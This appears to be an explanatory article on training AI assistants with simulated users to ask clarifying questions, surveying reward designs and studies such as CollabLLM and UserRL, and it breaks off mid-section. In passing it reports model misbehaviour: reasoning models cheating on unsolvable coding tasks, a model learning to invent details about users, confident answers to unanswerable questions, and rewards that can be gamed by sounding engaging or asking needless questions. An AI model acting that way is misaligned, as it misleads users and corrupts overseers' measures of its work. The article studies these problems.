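# Training AI assistants on simulated users to ask clarifying questions: does it make them more helpful to real people?

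## When is a clarifying question worth asking, and why do assistants guess instead?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. People use them to answer questions, write documents and, increasingly, make changes in calendars and codebases. Most people write to an assistant roughly as they would to a colleague, and they leave things out. A request is underspecified if it omits information the assistant needs to do what the user wants. A clarifying question asks which of several possible meanings or outcomes the user has in mind. Researchers now train language models to ask such questions by having them practise on simulated users, which are usually other language models playing the user. Whether this practice helps real people depends on what makes a question worth asking, and on why assistants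 without this training ask so few.

Suppose a user types "Cancel my meeting with Alex" on a day when the calendar shows a morning meeting with Alex Chen and an afternoon meeting with Alex Moreno. The assistant can guess, cancel the morning meeting and report that it is done. It can ask which Alex the user means. Or it can state an assumption and proceed: "I cancelled the 10 o'clock with Alex Chen; tell me if you meant Alex Moreno."

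When a request for information is ambiguous, an assistant can also answer every reading at once. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for the recorded investment in the Americas when the table has separate figures for leases and loans. They call a reply that lists both "overhedging" because it risks overwhelming the user. That seems harsh for two figures, but replies get harder to read as they cover more readings. The ambiguous search questions in a sample that Su and Cardie (2026) used to test language models in *Knowing but Not Showing* had about 4.3 readings each on average.

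### What the request leaves out

Sometimes a request leaves out a fact, as "Book me a flight to Boston" leaves out the date. Sometimes the wording has several meanings. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example "Who is the highest paid football player?", where "football" means different sports depending on who asks. Annotators for the AmbigQA dataset judged about 56% of a set of real Google queries ambiguous, often because of details such as an unstated year or country. In all these cases, the user already knows the missing detail and can give it in one short reply.

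A request like "Find me a good laptop" may have no single correct reading, because the user may never have decided how much battery life is worth in money or weight. Asking questions to learn what a user values is called preference elicitation, and the answers are often unreliable. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) observed that people find questions about their preferences hard, that many give inconsistent answers even after training, and that different techniques produce very different results for the same person. The assistant also has to decide when to stop asking, since it could refine its picture of the user indefinitely. It rarely needs a complete picture, because one answer can make many other questions irrelevant. If a buyer won't spend over 600 dollars, for example, the assistant can skip most questions about high-end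 graphics cards.

### The value of a question

Suppose a user asks for an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what they are eating, or what wood the table is made of. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use this example to make the point that both questions resolve something, yet if the image is for a furniture catalogue the one about the table is worth far more. So the value of a question lies in what its answer does to the final result. They write it as

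$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

where *h* is the conversation so far, *a* the question, *o* the user's answer, *y* the result the assistant delivers and *U* its worth to the user. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect to deliver once it has heard the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the best it can expect by acting now. The formula leaves out the cost of asking, which has to come off as well: the time, reading, writing and attention that the exchange takes from the user, together called the interaction burden. A question is worth asking when *V* is larger than that cost.

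In the two-meetings example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means Alex Chen and a 30% chance that they mean Alex Moreno. Cancelling the right meeting is worth 1 and cancelling the wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant acts now, it cancels the morning meeting, for an expected value of 0.7. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, it cancels the right meeting, for a value of 1. Asking therefore adds 0.3, and is worthwhile only if the user's effort in answering is less than 0.3 on the same scale. If the chances are 95% and 5%, asking adds only 0.05. Even a brief interruption might outweigh that, in which case the assistant should guess. Under-asking means guessing when the answer would have been worth the user's effort, and over-asking means asking when it would not.

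The amount a question can lower the score and still be worth asking rises with the harm a mistake would do. If Alex Moreno is a client who now has a cancellation notice in her inbox, the mistake should score below 0. If it scores −1, acting now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a question is worth asking if it lowers the score by no more than 0.6. If the mistake scores −4, acting now is worth −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for leaving the calendar alone. Asking is then better than doing nothing if the question lowers the score by less than 1.

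A question is worth less when a wrong guess is easy to fix. Suppose the user can correct the assistant by typing "no, the other one", which lowers the value of the result from 1 to 0.9. If the assistant has a 0.7 chance of guessing right, acting now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so asking first adds only 0.03. The same reasoning supports stating an assumption and going ahead, since the user can then catch a mistake while it is still easy to undo. This does little good if the user doesn't read the reply or if the notice has already gone out.

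A question is worth less when the user's answer is unreliable. If the user names the right meeting only 80% of the time, whichever meeting it is, an assistant that follows the answer is right 80% of the time, compared with 70% if it guesses, so the question is worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. At 70% reliability the question is worth nothing, because the answer "Moreno" then only makes the two meetings equally likely, which gives the assistant no reason to change its plan. A truthful answer is also worth nothing if the assistant asked the wrong question. In Zhang and colleagues' football example, an assistant asks whether the user has a particular time period in mind. The user says "currently", and someone who follows American football still gets the answer Cristiano Ronaldo.

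### Where the rule comes from

This way of deciding is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment. The expected utility of filling in an appointment is *p* times the utility of doing so when the user wants it, plus (1 − *p*) times the utility of doing so when the user doesn't. The expected utilities of doing nothing and of asking are calculated the same way. Plotted against *p*, each is a straight line, and the program should choose the action whose line is highest at the estimated *p*.

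Suppose, for illustration, that wanted help and rightly staying quiet are each worth 1, while unwanted help and missing a real need are each worth 0. Suppose also that a question is worth 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.7 if not. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below about 27%, ask when it is between 27% and 78%, and act when it is higher. Horvitz's account has these same two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting, and both depend on circumstances. When the user is absorbed in other work, unwanted help is worse than useless, and valuing it at −1 instead of 0 raises the upper threshold to about 89%. (A question would annoy that user more too, which would lower the threshold.) A hurried user loses more when the program fails to help, so the program should step in at a lower probability.

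Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Present-day assistants can also do just the clear part of a task, but people tend to overlook this option when they frame the choice as guessing or asking.

LookOut had to decide whether the user wanted one particular service. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, addressed the harder problem of finding out what the user values. Each question takes the user mental effort and time, and the answer may be wrong, so a question is worth asking if the expected value of its information outweighs the effort and time. Chajewska and colleagues had already built a procedure on this idea that asked the question with the highest value at each step and stopped once the expected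 loss from making a recommendation right away fell below a set threshold.

Boutilier objected that such a procedure looks only one question ahead. Suppose an assistant must choose between a safe restaurant, worth 0.6 to anyone, and a remarkable one, worth 1 to a user who both likes very spicy food and is willing to travel, and 0 to everyone else. Each condition holds with probability one half, independently. If the assistant asks only about spice, even a yes leaves the remarkable restaurant with an expected value of 0.5, still below 0.6. The answer can't change the choice, so the question is worth nothing by the one-step rule, and the same is true of the question about travel. If the assistant asks both questions, it has a one in four chance of delivering 1 instead of 0.6, which raises the expected result from 0.6 to 0.7. Boutilier therefore treated the whole exchange as a partially observable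 Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the user's preferences are hidden, and at every step the system may ask another question or commit to a decision.

To apply any of this, an assistant needs the probability of each reading and a rough idea of the stakes and the user's patience. Zhang and Choi point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that users differ in how much they value speed over care. The request itself contains very little of this information.

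### Assistants that notice and answer anyway

Language models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous, but they rarely ask for clarification. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given the questions to answer, the models answered directly more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, and they did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

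The gap is real, but Su and Cardie may overstate it a little. The models also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition of ambiguity is just a tendency to say yes. The other half of the test told them to answer, which gave them little reason to ask. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are also old by now. On *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that scores whole dialogues on both outcome and length, only Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than GPT-4.1. K2-Think V2, a model built for long reasoning, usually got to the right meaning there but still scored badly because it took so many turns. A model that almost never asks in one setting can ask sensibly in another. This makes the failure to ask look more like a habit than an inability, and habits of this kind come from training.

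### What the training pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and receives a score for each, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from people who compare replies, from an automatic check such as whether a sum matches the answer key, or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores conversations or answers in place of a human rater. A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that takes the person's place during training or testing.

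Pranav M R and colleagues delete details from a full description of an image and give the assistant a request written from what remains. A simulated user has the full description and answers the assistant's questions. The reward is the share of deleted details that an LLM judge finds in the assistant's final text. Asking questions can therefore raise the reward, unlike in much of the training that shaped existing assistants, where nobody answers the questions before scoring.

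The older explanation is that human raters undervalue clarifying questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into assistants, annotators commonly read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that annotators therefore judge a clarifying question without seeing the reply it would lead to. An annotator who has soccer in mind compares a complete answer about Ronaldo with a question that hasn't yet told her anything. To judge the question fairly, she would have to imagine her own answer and the assistant's reply to it. If seven annotators in ten think of soccer, a majority vote records the guess as the better reply, and the data no longer shows that it misled the other three. In terms of the formula, the rating includes only the value of acting now, not the value of acting after the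 user answers.

Assistants may plausibly guess because human raters dislike clarifying questions, but the direct evidence for this is thin. Zhang and colleagues call it speculation. They found that models trained on labels based on how the exchange ended did 4 to 5% better at giving each user the expected answer than models trained on ordinary labels. But they simulated the annotators from existing datasets, so the result shows that such labels teach models to ask useful questions, not how much real raters dislike those questions. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that models gave a number in reply to more than half of a set of unanswerable questions, and it too offers human ratings only as a plausible cause. Chen and colleagues give a broader explanation, that neither predicting text nor the usual training on preferences aims at resolving ambiguity.

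### Tasks with nobody to ask

A newer explanation for why assistants guess concerns the training of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Much of that training consists of maths and programming tasks with automatic checks. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made the argument in a 2026 forum post, *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, chiefly to explain why models cheat on tasks they cannot solve. A model that runs out of legitimate ideas for a coding problem during training has no user to tell, and only carrying on can earn a reward. Over very many such tasks, the model learns to carry on regardless. This habit suppresses admissions of defeat, and it would suppress requests for clarification in the same way.

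By this argument, adding some tasks that reward stopping may not be enough. If those tasks are all short, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist, the model can learn that stopping is rewarded early on but never after hours of work. And if different companies build the tasks with different ideas of when a user would welcome a question, there is no consistent pattern to learn, and the model defaults to finishing the job. The author calls all this speculative and admits having "no direct evidence" that the simulated users in commercial training are as careless and inconsistent as they would have to be for the argument to hold.

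There is indirect evidence for the first step, though. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small models on maths problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so on a solvable problem guessing had a higher expected reward whenever the guess had any chance of being right. After training on solvable problems alone, the models replied "I don't know" to at most 8% of a separate set of unsolvable problems. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned 1, three of the four models gave that reply to about 80% of the separate set. The smallest model barely changed, at 4%. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell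 by a few percentage points, and by up to ten on one set of only 40 problems.

Comparisons of finished models point the same way. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and found that reasoning training made them 24% worse on average at holding back when a question had no definite answer, including underspecified questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in reasoning models from six families, even when the prompt warned of missing information. The models did worse than human participants on the same kinds of question. They typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their chain of thought, then continued. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the weakness to reasoning training because the ordinary versions of the same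 models held back more readily. That inference is reasonable, but two published versions of a model can also differ in other ways.

All of this concerns declining to answer, which is different from asking a question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gets closer to asking by rewarding the model for naming the missing information. The model must then use the reply, and training on single answers seems to damage that skill too. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked at problems that a model trained this way got wrong five times in a row despite feedback. In nearly 70% of those cases, it gave the same wrong answer every time. To practise both asking and using the answer, a model needs someone to reply in far more conversations than researchers could staff with people, so they use simulated users.

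## How is an assistant trained on simulated users?

In each round of training, researchers choose a task whose right outcome they already know, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. They tell the simulated user the goal but keep it from the assistant. The simulated user opens with an incomplete request, and the two exchange messages until the user is satisfied or the conversation reaches a length limit. The assistant can try many different replies to the same request. A scoring program compares each result with the known outcome, and training makes the replies that led to high scores more likely.

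Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in this way on writing documents, writing code and solving hard maths problems. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. For the writing tasks, its instructions included a finished article from the website Medium as the document the user wanted. It was told to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and avoid copying from the article. For instance, a user who wants a 500-word essay with references should begin with just "Please generate an essay on climate change." Before each message, the simulator also wrote a private note on how the assistant's draft differed from the goal. It ended the chat when it judged that the goal was met or that the assistant couldn't help further.

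### Who knows the goal

The assistant can't be shown the goal, because then it would have no reason to ask. The simulated user needs the goal, because otherwise it would make up answers unconnected to the outcome that the scoring program checks. The scoring program needs the goal too, but possibly in another form, such as tests for a piece of code instead of a description of what the code should do.

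Something other than the simulated user can judge whether the conversation succeeded, as Lin and Tomlin (2025) point out in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*. If tests determine the score, a simulated user who is easy to please can't raise it. But the simulated user can still make the task too easy by revealing too much. For example, if it states its whole goal in reply to any question, the assistant learns that it doesn't matter which question it asks.

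A simulated user can also have information that a real one wouldn't. For example, CollabLLM's simulated user already has the finished essay when it asks for help writing it, so it can compare each draft with the final text and say exactly what is missing.

### A reward that looks ahead

Scoring each reply on its own would undervalue questions, just as annotators' rankings may. Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by the conversations it leads to. They call this the multiturn-aware reward:

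$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the assistant's reply, *g* is the user's goal and *f* is a possible continuation. *R\** is the score of the whole conversation, and the reward is the average of *R\** over the continuations that might follow.

The reward for asking a question minus the reward for answering directly estimates whether the question is worth asking, as *V* minus the user's effort did earlier. But the estimate depends on the assistant's current skill, so a good question can score badly if the assistant can't yet use the user's reply.

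The score of a conversation *t* has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(t,g) - \min\big(\lambda\, n(t),\, 1\big) + J(t)$$

*S* measures task success. For documents it is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the final text shares with the original article. For code it is whether the program passes its tests, and for maths whether the final answer is right. The middle term penalises length as a proxy for the interaction burden, and can't exceed 1. In it, *n* is the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *J* is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive and engaging the assistant was.

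Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0005 for code and maths, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. The untrained model's maths conversations averaged 3,400 tokens of assistant text. If the count covers the whole conversation, as in the formula, cutting 1,000 tokens from a conversation of that length would not change the reward. The penalty would then encourage brevity only in shorter conversations and in the early turns of long ones. For documents, whose lengths vary a lot, they used a smaller λ, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 10,000 tokens.

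Simulating every conversation to its end for every candidate reply would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues simulate only a few further turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. This limit is the look-ahead window. They used a window of two turns and averaged each reply's score over three simulated continuations. Two turns are just enough for Boutilier's restaurant problem, in which asking about spice and asking about travel are worthwhile only together. After the assistant asks one question, the first turn contains the user's answer and the other question, and the second contains the user's next answer and the recommendation. If a recommendation needed three questions, the simulation would end before the assistant made it, so the score would miss the first question's benefit.

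Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a function that uses NLTK, a Python toolkit, to tokenise a text file (split it into words). The untrained model immediately wrote a complete function, which also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words such as "the". The simulated user hadn't requested these changes and later objected, but the final version still failed. The trained model first asked about the choice of tokeniser, error handling and the installation of NLTK, and its final function passed every test.

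They then compared how different rewards score the two opening replies. An LLM judge of helpfulness scored the complete function higher because it looked more finished. A check of task success gave both replies zero, since the function was wrong and the questions contained no function. When the length penalty and the interactivity score were added, the questions scored slightly higher than the function. With simulated continuations, they scored far higher, especially when the window was two or three turns.

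This is one example that the researchers picked, but the tie at zero shows a general problem. Like "I don't know" in Shi and colleagues' maths training, a question earns nothing when only the success of the single reply counts, so a guess can only tie or win. Looking ahead removes this handicap. Suppose that after the questions, two of three simulated continuations end in working code, with an average of 800 tokens and a judge's score of 0.8. The reward is then 0.67 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.07. Suppose that after the guess only one continuation works, with an average of 1,200 tokens and a judge's score of 0.5. The reward is then 0.33 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.23. (These figures are invented, but they use the λ for code.)

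To train on these scores, Wu and colleagues generated several replies at the same point in a conversation, then scored and ranked them. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They trained the model first on ready-made conversations, about 500 for each kind of task, in which the larger GPT-4o played the assistant, and then on the model's own replies. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that uses the scores directly instead of turning them into pairs.

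### What CollabLLM gained in simulation

Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before training, and with the untrained model given a long prompt with instructions to ask clarifying questions and be proactive. The second comparison is more demanding, because anyone can write such a prompt. The table gives the scores out of 100, using the version of the model trained with DPO on its own replies as the trained model.

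| | Untrained | Untrained, prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths: accuracy | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The trained model did better than the prompted one on every measure and wrote 8 to 18% fewer tokens. The PPO version did even better on documents (38.5) and code (14.0), but was only slightly better than the prompted model on maths (13.0).

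Task success improves by an average of 18.5% over the prompted model, but this percentage looks large because the starting scores are so low. In maths, the score rises from 12.5 to 16.5, which means eight more problems solved if it covers all 200 in the set. Interactivity improves much more, by a reported average of 46.3%, though that figure is slightly too high. The 36.4% gain reported for maths matches a comparison with the untrained model, which scored 44.0, instead of the prompted model, which scored 46.0. Correcting this lowers the average to about 44%.

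An LLM judge scored interactivity, where the gains were largest. Its instructions reserve the top grade for an assistant that is very engaging and asks all relevant questions, and the training reward also included an interactivity score. The rise from 62 to 92 on documents therefore shows that training produced the behaviour it rewarded. It is much weaker evidence that the documents got better, and BLEU rose by less than two points. The reward adds its parts without weights, so the interactivity gain on documents added about 0.30 and the BLEU gain about 0.02. A model trained on that sum can raise its reward far more by sounding collaborative than by matching the article.

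The better evidence for looking ahead comes from comparing rewards on the document task. Wu and colleagues trained one model with a reward that scored task success, length and interactivity for the single reply, and others with a reward that scored the same three things using simulated continuations. The models trained with continuations wrote documents closer to the originals, used fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity. The interactivity score alone can't explain the difference, because every model's reward included it. But GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so these tests don't measure how the model does with anyone else. Wu and colleagues ran a separate study with 201 people to find that out.

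### Where the method came from

Dialogue systems learned from simulated users long before language models could play them. In 1997, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical model of conversations between people and computers from which a system could learn its strategy. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) developed the idea more fully. It treats the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem and the conversation as a Markov decision process, like Boutilier's model but with no hidden state. A single objective combines the qualities that matter for the application, as CollabLLM's reward does. Other researchers later fitted statistical models of users to recorded dialogues and let systems practise on them by trial and error. Those earlier systems needed a list of possible situations and actions, but a language model can now play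 the user in open conversation.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used role-played personas to teach a model to ask about preferences. The model being trained, called the Questioner, received an everyday request such as "Can you recommend me a good book to read" and could ask up to three questions. A Roleplayer answered as a particular character, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn who loves indie music. An Oracle, GPT-4, saw the character's full description and wrote a reference answer suited to them. A conversation scored well if it raised the probability that the original model, before this training, assigned to the reference answer. The Questioner held ten conversations for each pair of request and character. Andukuri and colleagues kept the best of the ten, trained the original model on its questions, and repeated the process with the improved model.

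After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72% of the time. But GPT-4 had also generated the characters and written the reference answers, so the trained model may have won partly by learning to give the kind of answers GPT-4 prefers. The win rate was lower when other models played the characters, at 65% with one and at most 62% with another.

Training seems to have helped mostly by teaching the model to make better use of the simulated users' answers, and only a little by improving its questions. Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write final responses from both its own conversations and the trained model's. The responses based on the trained model's conversations were preferred only 57% of the time after two rounds, and 50% after three.

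When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking them. They prevented this by also training it on its own final answers. When they trained it on the Oracle's answers instead, the win rate fell at first and then settled at 50%. The Oracle's answers contained details about the character that never came up in conversation, so the model learned to make up details about its users.

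Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to factual questions with several possible answers. They created one simulated user for each answer that human annotators had given. Each simulated user replied to each candidate clarifying question, and the model then answered. The candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. If two users expect different answers, a direct reply can satisfy only one of them and scores 0.5, while a question that gets both users the answers they expect scores 1. If a question and a direct reply tie, the direct reply wins, which discourages needless questions. They used the resulting rankings as training pairs for DPO.

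When they answered directly, three small models scored between 21 and 25 on F1, which measures how well a model's answers match the expected ones. Models trained on these rankings that always asked a clarifying question scored between 33 and 37. Models that could choose whether to ask did so for roughly 60% of the questions and scored between 24 and 29, losing most of the gain from always asking.

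Asking also raised scores by about 12 to 15 points on questions with only one accepted answer, even though those questions had nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general, but the simulated users may instead have given hints. A real person who asks who the highest-paid football player is knows which sport they mean but doesn't know the answer. These simulated users had the answer itself and no separate description of what the person meant. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can rule out many wrong answers without naming the right one. They also used different simulators for training and testing, but this doesn't prevent hints because both simulators had the answer.

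Chen and colleagues were more careful about this, giving their simulated user a summary of what the person wanted to know but not the reference answer. Their method, action-based contrastive training, also differs in how it decides when to ask a question. It starts from conversations whose assistant turns are each labeled "clarify" or "answer". It treats the original turn as the better response, and another model writes a worse one that takes the opposite action.

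During training, the assistant then produces its own reply. If a user asks for "information about airports" linked to some aircraft and the label is "clarify", a direct database query becomes the new example of a bad response. If the assistant asks a question, the simulated user replies and the conversation continues until the assistant gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the new good example if the answer is correct, and the new bad example if it is wrong, even when the question was good.

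On questions about financial tables, a model trained with this method on only 50 conversations scored 57 for answers that followed a clarifying question. A model given ordinary training on the same conversations scored 44. Without the simulated continuations, the method's score fell to 50, so the simulation contributed about half of the gain. Over all questions, however, the two models scored almost the same, 62 and 61. The simulation mainly taught the model to use users' answers to its clarifying questions, which fits what Andukuri and colleagues found.

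The advantage also shrank as the training data grew. On database queries, the share of final queries that returned the right result was 44% against 22% with 50 conversations, but 52% against 51% with 250. Ordinary training on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63%. Simulated practice looks most useful here when real examples are scarce, as they usually are for conversations with good clarifying questions. The method needs labels made in advance to mark when a question is due, but Chen and colleagues found that a language model could supply them almost as well as people. Zhang and colleagues' method and CollabLLM need no such labels, because they use the outcome of the conversation to judge whether a question was due.

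### Scoring turns and scoring whole conversations

With all of these methods, researchers must still decide which parts of a successful conversation deserve the credit. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in eight training environments. In one, the assistant must find out what is missing from a vague request. In another, it plans a trip for a user whose preferences it must discover. The other six involve customer service, web search, guessing what the user is thinking of, working out a hidden rule for numbers, solving a story puzzle and changing the user's opinion. A language model writes the user's messages. In most environments, the assistant earns points during the conversation, for instance each time it uncovers a missing detail.

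Qian and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Both models first learned to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant. Without this step, reinforcement learning stopped improving the models early, at a lower level of performance. During reinforcement learning, the models attempted each task eight times, and training made attempts like those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The larger Qwen3-32B simulated the user in training, and GPT-4o did so in testing, except in a small trial with people.

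Training collapsed when Qian and colleagues credited each turn only with the points it earned. In the guessing game, a question that rules out half the possibilities earns no points, so the model gets no credit for asking it, even though it made the later success possible. They therefore tried three other ways of dividing credit between turns. One gives every turn the same credit. Another passes credit back from later points, so that turns shortly before a success receive more. The third gives every turn some credit and adds more for the points it earned.

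They also compared two ways of scoring the whole conversation. One adds up the points. The other discounts later points, so that reaching the goal sooner scores higher. For example, if each further turn reduces a point's value by a fifth, a point earned on the second turn is worth 0.8 and one earned on the fifth is worth about 0.41.

Qian and colleagues conclude that how the whole conversation is scored matters more than how credit is divided between turns. Their results support this, though by a modest margin. With equal credit for every turn, changing from simple addition to the discounted score raised the average result from 0.51 to 0.57 for the larger model and from 0.47 to 0.53 for the smaller one. With the discounted score, the three ways of dividing credit gave results within 0.03 of each other for the larger model and within 0.04 for the smaller one, and equal credit did best for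 both.

The results also vary widely between environments, which the average doesn't show. Trip planning makes up 471 of the 1,010 test tasks, so it accounts for nearly half of the average. The smaller model's score there rose from 0.14 to 0.51, but trip planning was one of the five environments used for training. In the environment about vague requests, which was not used for training, the same model's score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81 (scores in that environment can exceed 1). With other ways of scoring, it ended up slightly or clearly below its starting score. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.83. Practice at discovering a traveller's preferences thus carried over only weakly to clarifying other requests, although the untrained models were already good at this and had less room to improve.

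The trained models learned to keep a conversation productive for longer. The untrained Qwen3 models earned their last points after two or three turns on average, while the trained ones kept earning them until the fifth or sixth. Using GPT-4o as the simulated user in training gave somewhat better results than using Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, so the models trained with it may just have adapted to GPT-4o in particular.

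Equal credit may have worked best only because the alternatives are crude. The method that gives every turn some credit gives the same amount to all turns that earned no points, whether the assistant asked an insightful question or an irrelevant one. The method that passes credit back gives more credit to turns just before a success, even when the decisive question came much earlier. Qian and colleagues think that better training needs finer signals of what each turn contributed, and that these signals will probably have to differ between kinds of task.

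## What should the reward pay for: the question, the information or the finished task?

The most direct way to make an assistant ask more is to reward each question. Suppose a right result scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, each question adds 0.2, and the extra turn it takes subtracts 0.1. A question whose answer changes nothing then adds a net 0.1, so an assistant that may ask three questions can gain 0.3 without learning anything useful. Asking raises the reward whenever *V*, the improvement that the answer brings to the result, is above −0.1, which includes questions that make the result slightly worse.

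Without the bonus, asking increases the reward only when *V* is above 0.1. If 0.1 accurately reflects the user's effort, this is the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking.

An assistant learns only from what it tries, which is a problem if it rarely asks questions at first. If it asks in 2% of its attempts, and training compares five attempts at each request, about 90% of these groups contain no question and so can't show that asking would have scored higher. Early in training, the assistant may also use the answer badly. In the two-meetings example, a guess is right 70% of the time. Suppose the assistant cancels the right meeting only 75% of the time after hearing which Alex the user means. Asking then adds 0.05 to its average score, but the question penalty subtracts 0.1, so training makes questions even rarer.

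In 2025 and 2026, six teams published reward designs that handle this trade-off differently. All six used language models to answer the assistant's questions, so their results show what works on simulated users.

### A bonus for asking

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle bookings for restaurants, hotels and trains. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 25,000 practice conversations with deliberate ambiguities and marked the turns where a question was due. The reward for a turn is

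$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{question}}$$

*R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the reply contains reasoning followed by a clarifying question, each inside the right markers, with partial credit if only one appears. An LLM judge sets *R*<sub>question</sub> to 1 for a relevant, specific question and to 0 for a poor question or none. The reward doesn't depend on whether the booking succeeds.

With Claude Sonnet 4 playing the user, the trained model completed 46.2% of its tasks, compared with 25.6% before training. Conversations also got shorter, from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so the bonus didn't lead to endless questions on these tasks. But nothing in the reward prevents them, because a turn without a question scores lower on both parts, even if the user has already said everything the assistant needs. Early in training, the model's reasoning often ended with "No further clarification is needed". Later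 it was more like "I should confirm the user's current travel plans". Acikgoz and colleagues interpret this as more careful thinking, but a model would learn the same habit from a reward that never favours a turn without a question. They acknowledge that the lack of a penalty for needless questions could encourage long or repetitive ones.

The details of the scoring may not have mattered much. The researchers also trained a model with DPO, on pairs that contrasted a successful conversation with one that left out the clarifying questions and failed. This model completed 45.7% of the tasks, compared with 46.2% for the other model, and that difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Both models may have learned mainly that asking clarifying questions works better than not asking, which was true throughout their training data.

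### Nothing but the finished task

The opposite design is *R* = *S*, where *S* is the success of the finished task. An assistant can't raise this reward with pointless questions. But without a penalty for each turn, it gains from asking any question with *V* above zero, regardless of how much effort the user needs to answer it.

This reward also leaves the beginner's problem unsolved, because an assistant that asks the right question but then fails the task gets the same zero as one that asks nothing and fails. When every attempt at a task gets the same score, training has nothing to compare. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, measured how often this happens early in training. They trained two small Qwen models on five attempts per task, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. All five attempts got the same score in 38 to 42% of groups in the eight environments that Qian and colleagues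 built, and in 76 to 81% of groups in a set of long customer-service tasks, where the models nearly always failed.

### Credit for information

Three of the teams therefore reward the assistant for what it learns from each answer. Each measures how much the answer raises the probability of a piece of text, but the teams choose different pieces. In the formulas, *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question and *o* is the user's answer.

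Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a description of the user's true goal *g*, which is *L* tokens long:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\big[\log P(g \mid h,a,o) - \log P(g \mid h)\big]$$

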